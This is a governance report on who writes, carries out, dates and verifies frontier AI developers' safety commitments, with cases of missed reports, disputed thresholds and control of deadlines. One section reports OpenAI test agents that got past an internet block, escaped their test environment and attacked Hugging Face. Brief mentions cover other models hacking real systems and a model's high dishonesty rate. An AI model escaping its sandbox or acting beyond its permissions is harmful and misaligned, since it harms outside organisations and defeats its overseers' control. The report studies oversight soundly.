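# Separating those who write AI risk plans from those who verify their execution

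## AI risk plans and the people who write, carry out, date and check them

A safety framework is a document in which a company that trains highly capable AI models explains how it will look for severe dangers in them, such as help with making biological weapons, and what it will do if it finds any. Some companies also list safeguards they intend to build, with target dates, and set schedules for reports on risk. In most cases the company that writes the plan also carries it out, chooses the dates and judges whether it has done what it promised. In other industries, outsiders do some of this work. Independent auditors certify a listed company's accounts and regulators license new drugs, but AI developers have only begun to divide the work in this way.

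### What a framework contains

The parts of an AI risk plan are much the same from company to company. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares the twelve frameworks that developers had published by December 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had proposed such frameworks two years earlier.

Nine of the twelve plans contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need stronger protection. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. Developers run tests to learn whether a model is near a threshold. A careless test can miss dangerous knowledge in a model that refuses dangerous requests. Seven developers therefore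 commit to testing a model's full ability, for instance by retraining a copy so that it stops refusing.

Eleven of the twelve developers promise to secure their model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy, and all twelve promise to limit what users can get the model to do. Nine state conditions for holding back a release, and eight state conditions for stopping development.

Nine developers say when they will run tests, but they often tie the tests to an event, such as a release, rather than a date. Microsoft and the Korean company Naver set more specific schedules, with a first round of tests at least every six months at Microsoft and tests every quarter at Naver. Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months. All twelve frameworks cover accountability and how the company may change the document.

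In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would have insiders and outsiders test their systems before release. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that September. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK government announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gave the original signatories until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish. In late 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed four of the original sixteen as having published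 no framework: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. The signatories promised very little about checking, agreeing only to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing whether a company adheres to its framework.

### Five roles

Turning a plan into action involves five roles. The **author** writes the commitments, which are promises specific enough that someone could check whether the company kept them. The **implementer** carries them out by running the tests, building the safeguards and writing the reports. The **timeline-setter** sets the dates and may move them. The **verifier** checks whether the implementer carried out the commitments. The **enforcer** can impose a consequence if they were not carried out, such as blocking a release, fining the company or removing a manager.

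One person can hold several of these roles. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a share in writing, implementing, verifying and enforcing the company's policy. Under the policy, the officer proposes changes, oversees implementation, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, receives reports of noncompliance and rules on what the policy means. To counterbalance this, the board approves changes to the policy, staff can complain to an executive who does not report to the officer, and complaints about the officer go to at least one board member.

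Anthropic also sets its own dates. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which the company describes as "not hard commitments" but says it will grade itself against. One goal, recorded in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to have an internal method by 1 January 2027 for finding ways past the company's weapons-related safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it rewards for finding them. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing its own system's results with the outsiders'. The company chose the date, did the work and judged the result. Nothing suggests that the comparison was wrong, but a reader of the web page can confirm only the date.

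### Four ways of dividing the work

In the simplest arrangement, the developer's own managers write the plan, set its dates, carry it out, review the result and decide what happens after a failure. Cohere, a Canadian developer, comes close to this. Its chief executive delegates the final decision on whether a product is safe to the chief scientist, although customers may run their own tests.

A company can have an internal audit team verify its plan. The team's members are employees, but they report to the board rather than to the managers they check. Management still writes the plan and sets its dates, and the board can choose to enforce it. Microsoft places its framework under independent internal audit and board oversight.

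A company can hire an outsider to check whether it follows its plan. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its procedures about once a year, and G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, promises an annual external review of its framework. The developer usually chooses and pays the reviewer. It also controls the dates and decides what to do about the findings.

A public body with legal powers can set or approve the dates, check the work and punish failure, while the developer still writes most of the plan and carries it out. Medicines regulators work this way when they approve a drug early and order its maker to finish a further trial by a fixed date. AI laws in California and the European Union include parts of this arrangement. Government institutes that test models by agreement with developers are a weaker version, because they have no power over dates or penalties.

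### Four kinds of slippage

Slippage is any gap between what a developer promised in a plan and what it did. Suppose a developer publishes a plan in which it commits to finish its danger tests before it releases any model, complete a security upgrade by 30 June, and publish a risk report every quarter. Each commitment can fail in four ways.

| Commitment | Late | Skipped | Done in form only | Removed by rewriting |
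|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests finished before release | Testers finish a week after the release | One model goes out with no tests | Testers use a version that refuses every dangerous question, and record a pass | Managers redefine "release" to leave out previews for selected customers |
| Security upgrade by 30 June | Engineers finish on 20 August | The upgrade never happens | New controls are in place, but hundreds of staff keep a way round them | On 28 June the date becomes "as soon as practicable" |
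| Risk report every quarter | The spring report comes out in September | No spring report appears | The spring report repeats the winter one with a new date | "Every quarter" becomes "periodically" |

Some of these failures are easier to see than others. Anyone can notice that a public report has not appeared, but people outside the company can't tell that the security upgrade is seven weeks late unless someone inside tells them. To catch work done in form only, a verifier needs access to the work and enough skill to recognize a proper test. A rewrite is easy to spot if the company publishes its old versions with the changes marked, as Anthropic does for most of its revisions, and hard to spot if the old text disappears.

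Real cases mix these kinds of failure. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month interval ended. It responded by extending the interval to six months in the new version of the policy. Anthropic said that the extra days had produced better tests and that a short interval encourages rushed ones, which is plausible. It also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, a mild case of work done in form only. It judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk, and the public knows of the lapses because Anthropic published them.

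Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it replaced the policy with a third version. It had previously committed to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates the plans it expects to carry out regardless of what others do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite conceded that people had easily come to believe the company was binding itself to a unilateral pause, and held Anthropic responsible for that impression. Readers can reasonably disagree about whether the company broke a promise or corrected a bad one, but this report counts the change as slippage either way because Anthropic dropped a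 commitment. Every framework needs some room for revision, since the science behind it changes.

### Keeping to a plan and having a good one

Two reviewers could reach opposite verdicts on the invented plan without either making a mistake. One might be doing a **compliance review**, which checks whether the developer did what its plan says, and the other a **substantive review**, which checks whether the developer's safety conclusions are well supported, whatever the plan says. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) makes a similar distinction, using the term "adequacy review" for an examination of whether a framework and the way a company implements it are good enough to control the risks.

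Under the first commitment, the developer promises to finish its tests before release but doesn't say what the tests must show. It could find that a model gives expert help with a nerve agent, release the model the next day, and still pass a compliance review. It could also test for the wrong dangers, on schedule, for years. Conversely, Anthropic's three-day delay plainly breached the interval it had set, but a substantive reviewer might well have preferred the later, better tests.

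A compliance review can therefore be no stricter than the plan behind it. Three of the twelve frameworks that METR compared have no capability thresholds, so a compliance reviewer would have no threshold to hold those companies to. A developer that expects a compliance review also has a reason to promise only what it is sure to deliver. Substantive review has a different weakness, because it depends on expert judgement, which a developer can dispute much more easily than a missed date.

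Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review. The yearly review covers what the company calls "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic also says it will work toward having outside experts comment publicly on its risk reports, including on the strength of the reasoning and on any claims they reject. The policy requires this second review if a report covers models above the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company alongside its board, asks for one. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want the two combined in a single audit, in which outsiders check whether a company's specific claims are true and measure its systems and practices against outside standards.

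### For and against separating the roles

The first argument for separation is self-interest. Brundage and colleagues describe a developer as trying to build more capable models faster than its rivals while also having to judge whether its own model is too dangerous to release. Managers who want to meet a launch date can press safety staff to narrow their checks or sign off early. Familiarity is a separate problem that would remain even if everyone's motives were good. People who have worked together on a plan tend to share its assumptions and keep their doubts to themselves, and a newcomer may ask a question that nobody on the team had considered.

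Homewood and colleagues add that directors, senior managers and most employees, like the public, may not know what the implementers are doing, so a verifier can be useful to the company's own board. Staff sometimes tell a reviewer what they have not told their managers, and people tend to work better when they expect an audit. The evidence for both points comes from research on auditing in general, not from studies of AI developers. Some of the people arguing for verification also have a stake in it, since *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors who work at METR and Apollo Research, which could do the auditing.

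One argument against separation is that the people who wrote the plan and did the work know the most about both. Brundage and colleagues, who favour outside audits, accept that outsiders often lack the access they would need to assess risk. Homewood and colleagues list drawbacks of giving outsiders access: leaks of secret information, fees, the time of senior staff, employees who guard their words in front of a reviewer, and the chance that a mistaken clean report makes everyone less careful. Outsiders can also be slow to learn of delays. If a reviewer comes once a year, in early June, a security upgrade due on 30 June can be eleven months late before the reviewer hears of it. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

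Developers have recently tried to address this problem by bringing in outsiders. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, partly to verify that it keeps its safety commitments. A month later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it said it had begun giving similar access to a team from METR, which will publish its findings. Between the two announcements, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. An embedded evaluator should see more than a yearly visitor, and see it sooner, but will also spend every day among the people being evaluated and may come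 to share their assumptions. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), has since proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation cover embedded evaluators, along with risk assessment, testing and auditing.

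## What slipped when developers checked themselves, and who noticed

Until embedded evaluators began work in 2026, outsiders checking whether a developer had kept its safety promises usually had to rely on what it published. They caught many lapses this way, especially missing documents. Failures inside a company, such as a badly designed test or a warning that managers set aside, came out only when the company or its staff chose to disclose them.

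### Sixteen companies scored on their promises

The first comprehensive check covered AI companies' promises to the White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to staff who need it. They gave a company a point wherever documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

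On average the companies scored a little over half. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple came last with 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the company scores it describes.)

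A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence. A company might secure its model weights well but not disclose how, since the details could help someone steal them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A point can also mislead, because the researchers could not check inside the companies whether the work matched the documents. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they did not produce any.

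The scores therefore measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. They can show that a company has told the public nothing about a promise, but not whether the company kept it. The researchers blame the design of the scheme, which had companies make public promises but included no way to monitor what they did next or report it to the public. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as completion, and that companies report on each one, for example after six months.

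### Missing and late safety reports

Google scored 77% on the evidence available at the end of 2024. In late March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most capable model yet, without a model card. A model card explains how the developer tested a model and what risks it found. Google had promised the White House such reports for major new models and had made similar promises to the G7 countries and at Seoul. The newsletter Transformer pointed out the missing card in *Google breaks its promises*. On 2 April Google told reporters that a card was "forthcoming", but it still had not appeared a week later, when Nolan and Kahn (2025) published *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

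Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model. One governance expert called the card "meager", Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. A longer report followed in late June. In August, sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, in an open letter published by the activist group PauseAI. Google replied that it was keeping those promises and that the UK's AI Security Institute had been among the model's testers, according to Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. In April, the company had not answered reporters who asked whether the institute had tested the model.

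Part of the argument was about what counts as a release. Google called the March version a "preview" and said it would publish a full technical report with the final one. The lawmakers asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because, it said, the model was "not a frontier model". The White House promise covered only models more powerful than the existing frontier, so OpenAI may have been within its terms. OpenAI has less of an excuse for Deep Research, which it released weeks before publishing the safety report.

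Elon Musk's xAI went further and released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report at all, although it had promised at Seoul to be open about its models' risks. Samuel Marks, a researcher at its rival Anthropic, publicly called the omission "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but he gave no results (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

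xAI was also late with its safety framework, which the Seoul signatories had agreed to publish by February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group, checked the signatories that month and found that companies had fallen short. xAI had published a draft made up largely of placeholders, and it did not produce a fuller version until August.

### Thresholds that developers said did not apply

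Under its August framework, xAI would release a model only if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. About a week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that gave dishonest answers 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model meant for coding, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which is based on The Midas Project's tracking of such policies.

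The AI Lab Watch post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that the framework made no exception for coding models. It also noted that xAI had not said whether it met its other limit, on how often a model answers forbidden questions. The post called both limits nearly meaningless as measures of safety. If so, a model could have passed a compliance review without much evidence that it was safe.

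Two disputes from February 2026 are harder to judge. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, once a model reaches a "High" level of cybersecurity ability. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI placed at that level. OpenAI said in the introduction to the model's safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The company argued that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant this requirement only for models that can also work alone for long periods, an ability it says it has no robust way to measure. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler read the wording as clear.

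The other dispute concerns Google, which had promised new tests whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". On 12 February it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, and the new version scored 84.6% on a set of abstract puzzles, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When The Midas Project asked about new risk tests, Google pointed to the old ones, then added that it had run more and that they had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated mode had already been running on this new model. If so, Google had cited tests of the wrong model. The inference is plausible, but it is based on release dates and scores.

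### The Hugging Face incident and the warnings before it

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing escaped from their test environment and broke into other organisations' systems. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI describes the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as the most severe activity of this kind that it has identified from its models.

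Agents in an OpenAI evaluation first got round the block on internet access on 26 May, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws its dates from a company presentation. An internal team noticed unauthorised internet use at about that time, but *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI let the evaluation continue.

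On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. These details come from OpenAI's technical report, in which the company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when it asked the company to cancel some credentials, which Hugging Face had already cancelled because of the attack. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July, about eight weeks after its staff first noticed agents going online.

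Months before the agents escaped, two employees raised a broader concern in emails to top executives, saying that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response (Business Standard's reprint of the article, 2026). Independent security researchers also told the newspaper that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports of ways to read its employees' messages and its users' chats. OpenAI told the newspaper that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

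The employees complained about poor monitoring rather than a particular broken promise, so this is only loosely slippage. The case is still revealing because people inside the company had noticed the danger and said so. The on-call staff and the executives chose to carry on, and the executives cited the release schedule. Another verifier might have changed little without the power to stop the tests or a way to reach someone who had it.

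Staff who escalate their concerns may risk their jobs. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the incident. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

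OpenAI says all three broke its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It has not published the specific reasons, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. In a joint letter, the three said the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak, which could be true even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss them.

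Companies can also ask staff to sign terms that discourage them from speaking out. Among the companies graded in the *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so after journalists revealed that the policy severely restricted criticism of the company. In March 2026, Anthropic posted an expanded policy for reporting breaches of its own framework, which added channels for complaints and let staff ask informally whether something might be a breach.

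### Ten cases compared

The table sets out ten cases. It leaves out promises that a developer removed by rewriting its policy, as Anthropic did in 2026.

| Developer and promise | What happened | How soon someone noticed | Who drew attention to it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: test models on a fixed schedule and in set ways | Four lapses in the policy's first year | Unknown; public in October 2024 | Anthropic | Longer interval, plans to track compliance better |
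| OpenAI: publish safety reports with major models | Deep Research report came weeks late | Visible at release | Journalists | OpenAI published the report |
| Seoul signatories: publish a framework by February 2025 | xAI published placeholders; several others had nothing by late 2025 | The same month | Campaigners | xAI published a fuller version in August |
| Google: publish safety reports with major models | Gemini 2.5 Pro card came three weeks late | About a week | Journalists | Short card in April, longer report in June |
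| xAI: be open about models' risks | Grok 4 came out with no safety report | The same month | Journalists and a rival's researcher | First xAI model card in August |
| xAI: release no model that is dishonest half the time | Grok Code Fast 1 scored 71.9% | Within weeks | A blogger and campaigners | xAI said the limit did not apply |
| OpenAI: add safeguards at "High" cyber ability | GPT-5.3-Codex may have lacked some (disputed) | Within about two months | Campaigners and commentators | OpenAI called its wording ambiguous |
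| Google: run new tests after a jump in ability | No new tests published for Deep Think (disputed) | Within a week | Campaigners | Card for the next model a week later |
| OpenAI: keep test agents offline (an internal rule) | Agents got online and attacked Hugging Face | Staff within days; public after eight weeks | OpenAI, after Hugging Face had responded to the attack | OpenAI paused some work on models |
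| OpenAI: monitor models during tests (no specific promise) | Executives set aside two employees' warnings | Staff months before the attack; public in September 2026 | Staff, through journalists | No added security at the time, staff said |

Journalists drew attention to three of these cases, and campaigners or independent writers to four. In all seven, the main clue was something anyone could check, such as a missing report or a published score. The other three cases depended on knowledge of what had happened inside a company. The developers disclosed two of them, and staff revealed the third through a newspaper.

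How developers responded depended on the complaint. When outsiders pointed out a missing document, the developer usually produced it eventually, though Google, at least, had said it would do so anyway. When outsiders accused a company of crossing its own threshold or leaving out a required safeguard, the company answered that the rule did not apply, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute before the model went on sale.

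### Slippage that nobody reported

The table can include only failures that somebody noticed and made public, so it doesn't show that outsiders catch most slippage. It also doesn't show that they catch it quickly, because the cases they found within days were the ones in plain view.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its agents' past activity and has been notifying other organisations the agents affected, according to NPR. Sabin notes that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Not all of these incidents were broken promises, but they show how much can happen inside a test without the public hearing of it.

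Slippage is even harder to see when it involves a judgement. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, has described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" under the old policy, because the opposite finding could have forced a costly slowdown. Gallagher, who quotes him, adds that he does not believe Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. An outsider would have trouble checking this, because if a team talked itself into a convenient reading of an unclear test result, the published report could look much like an honest one.

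The record is also unfair to companies that publish detailed tests, because critics can compare those tests with the next year's. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic the best score in every area, but marked it down because its latest risk assessment did not include a human uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. A company that had never published such a trial could not have been marked down for dropping it.

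Anthropic's 2024 review is the best evidence here that a company can usefully check itself. Besides the late tests and weak methods, Anthropic disclosed two lapses that outsiders would have struggled to find. It had replaced the tasks it used to test whether a model could work on its own, but had not first updated its policy, which on one reading the policy required. It had also not designed its tests in one area to show the safety margin the policy called for, because its methods could not measure that margin with confidence. Nobody had publicly accused it of either lapse. The company also said it needed a better process for tracking its own compliance, so it may have missed other lapses.

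## Who sets the deadlines and who may change them

When Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its tests had finished three days late, it also changed the rule to allow six months between rounds of testing instead of three. Under the new rule, the same tests would have been almost three months early. Who controls the deadlines matters as much as who checks the work, because even an honest, skilled verifier who sees only the latest deadline can pass late work as on time.

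### Measuring one delay against two dates

Suppose a developer promises a safeguard by 30 June. Its managers later move the date to 30 September, and the engineers finish on 15 October. Against the September date, the safeguard is 15 days late. Against the June date it is 107 days late: 31 days in July, 31 in August, 30 in September and 15 in October. The managers added the other 92 days when they moved the date:

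total delay (107) = days added by moving the date (92) + days late against the latest date (15)

The sum works for any number of changes, as long as someone has recorded them all. Without that record, managers can always bring the last figure down to zero by moving the deadline again. If they had moved it to October 15 in early October, the safeguard would have arrived on time, but the company would still have gone without it for 107 days.

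The choice of date also affects how soon anyone notices a problem. A verifier who visits on 1 August and knows the June date finds a safeguard 32 days overdue. If the verifier has only the September date, there is nothing to report until October.

A verifier therefore needs the original date, or baseline, and a log of every change to it. Each entry should give the old and new dates, the reason, who approved the change and when. The approval date is useful because managers who postpone a June deadline in March have probably learned something about the work, while managers who postpone it on 28 June have probably run out of time. The verifier can then report both the 107 days, which measure how long the protection was missing, and the 15 days, which measure how well the team predicted its own work after replanning.

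The baseline has to cover the content of a promise as well as its date. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote about which attackers its security standard had to withstand. The old text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning staff working for a government. The new text excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. The deadlines stayed the same, but the standard became easier to meet. Anthropic described the revision as minor and published a copy with the changes marked, so a reviewer could at least take it into account.

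### Deadlines that depend on an event

Many commitments have no calendar date. Instead, the developer promises to act before a release or once a model reaches some level of ability, so whoever decides that the event has happened effectively sets the deadline. Anthropic's policy used to require that, once a model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research, the company produce a written case about the risks of models pursuing harmful aims of their own. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold. It also acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

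A company in that position can postpone a duty without changing its plan, so a log of changes would not show the delay. Anthropic had partly dealt with this when it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, by making a simpler promise to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 that same February. The simpler promise leaves less room for dispute, though people can still disagree about whether one model is clearly more capable than another.

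Government deadlines can depend on events too. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department was due to publish a review identifying burdensome state AI laws. The Federal Communications Commission's deadline to consider a national reporting standard for AI was 90 days after the review identified those laws. While the review is late, the 90 days do not begin, so the commission has missed no deadline. A verifier who checked each agency separately would count only the review as late, even though its delay also held up the commission's work.

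### Anthropic's dated goals

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to meet higher standards of security and protection against misuse once a model reached certain thresholds. The company published some of its plans for meeting these standards. A list from October 2024 describes four layers of defence against misuse and seventeen security measures, such as requiring several people to approve access to model weights and planting fake weights as bait for thieves. Anthropic called these plans non-binding and gave no dates for them.

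In the third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to keep its own risk acceptable whatever its rivals did, and put its planned safety work into the Frontier Safety Roadmap as goals rather than firm commitments. These changes bind Anthropic to less than before, although goals with target dates are easier to check than the undated plans of 2024.

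Tracing what became of each old requirement is harder. Anthropic's list of versions links to marked-up copies for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, which made by far the largest changes. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might have been unreadable. A verifier would get more use from a table showing whether each old requirement had become a firm commitment, a goal or a recommendation, or had disappeared.

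On 2 April, about five weeks after the new policy took effect, Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of the roadmap's goals. It had launched ambitious research projects, which it calls "moonshots", and replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects. It had also finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. In October, it declared a third goal, on testing its weapons safeguards, complete ahead of its date.

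This is a good record of punctuality, but the April goals were not very demanding. A company can launch a research project on time and learn nothing from it, and outsiders cannot judge the quality of an internal report. Replacing a goal after reaching it is ordinary planning, but if Anthropic replaced a goal it had not reached, that would be slippage, and outsiders would have to rely on the company's own announcements to know which had happened.

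Anthropic concluded in a 2024 review that its policies needed more flexibility. It defended the 2026 rewrite mainly by pointing to competition from less careful developers, and critics replied that it had broken its promise. The timing gives their complaint some force. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had said it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold that would bring new obligations. That difficulty could also support Anthropic's side, since a threshold that nobody can measure confidently is a poor basis for a binding promise. Either way, Anthropic could release itself from the promise without the agreement of anyone outside the company.

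### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX. The accord has four layers, which Mascellino sets out:

- **Internal controls** monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into other systems.
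- **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls work.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed.

In this report's terms, the accord assigns the verifier's role three times and makes the board committee something like an enforcer. It is also unusually clear about follow-up, since both the internal team and the committee must ensure that the company corrects problems found in the checks.

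At first it had no dates. On 3 December, about nine weeks after the signing, the companies and the administration agreed on some, and the White House posted them on X that evening. The table lists the dates reported in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The last column covers what an outsider could check.

| Deadline | Each company's commitment | What an outsider could check |
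|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only what the company chooses to disclose |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The appointment, if the company or auditor announces it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Only what the company chooses to disclose |
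| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check that the company is following the accord | Only what the company chooses to disclose |

Most of these deadlines are for getting organised. The companies must hire auditors by the end of December, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract on 30 December, receive the first findings in 2028 and still have met its deadline. The board commitment is even weaker. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" hold the meeting by 31 January. A company whose committee first met in March could still say that it had aimed for January.

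The roadmap commitment matters most for control of the dates. It requires each company to announce a timeline for its technical safety controls by 31 December. The government has agreed the date for that announcement, but each company still sets the dates for its own controls. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there is no deadline for fully implementing the safeguards and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" they must cover.

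The companies also have a lot of freedom over what they deliver. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the accord lets them define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour, because the accord does not define who is qualified to carry them out. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does lack this definition. Anthropic already has evaluators from Accenture and METR working inside the company. If either counts as the "auditor or evaluator" in the accord, Anthropic had already met that deadline when it was set.

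### The task force that agreed the dates

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, is one of three vice chairs. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

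The White House has not publicly said who will judge whether the companies meet their deadlines. The most likely candidate is a working group on the accord, which Clayton runs with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Another vice chair, Emil Michael, is building a system through which companies will warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. That system could reveal a dangerous incident within days, but it would not necessarily show that a company had failed to write its internal standards.

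The charter gives the task force 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. Counted from 15 October, that period ends on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the companies' last deadline. Someone would have to keep tracking the roadmaps that the companies announce in December well after that, since most of the work in them will presumably be due later. Faisal also reports that the task force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This may be efficient, but it puts a body that represents the companies between each of them and the officials most likely to ask about a missed deadline.

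In an October warning about incidents, the task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". The accord has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump has called the accord "morally binding" and, Mascellino reported, said AI companies should police themselves.

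### Moving a date under each arrangement

Anthropic can change a date in its roadmap without asking anyone outside the company. Under the accord, six companies and the administration agreed on the dates, but they have published no procedure for changing them. One company might ask the task force for more time, or all six might agree on a later date at another meeting. A company could also let the date pass and see whether anyone objects.

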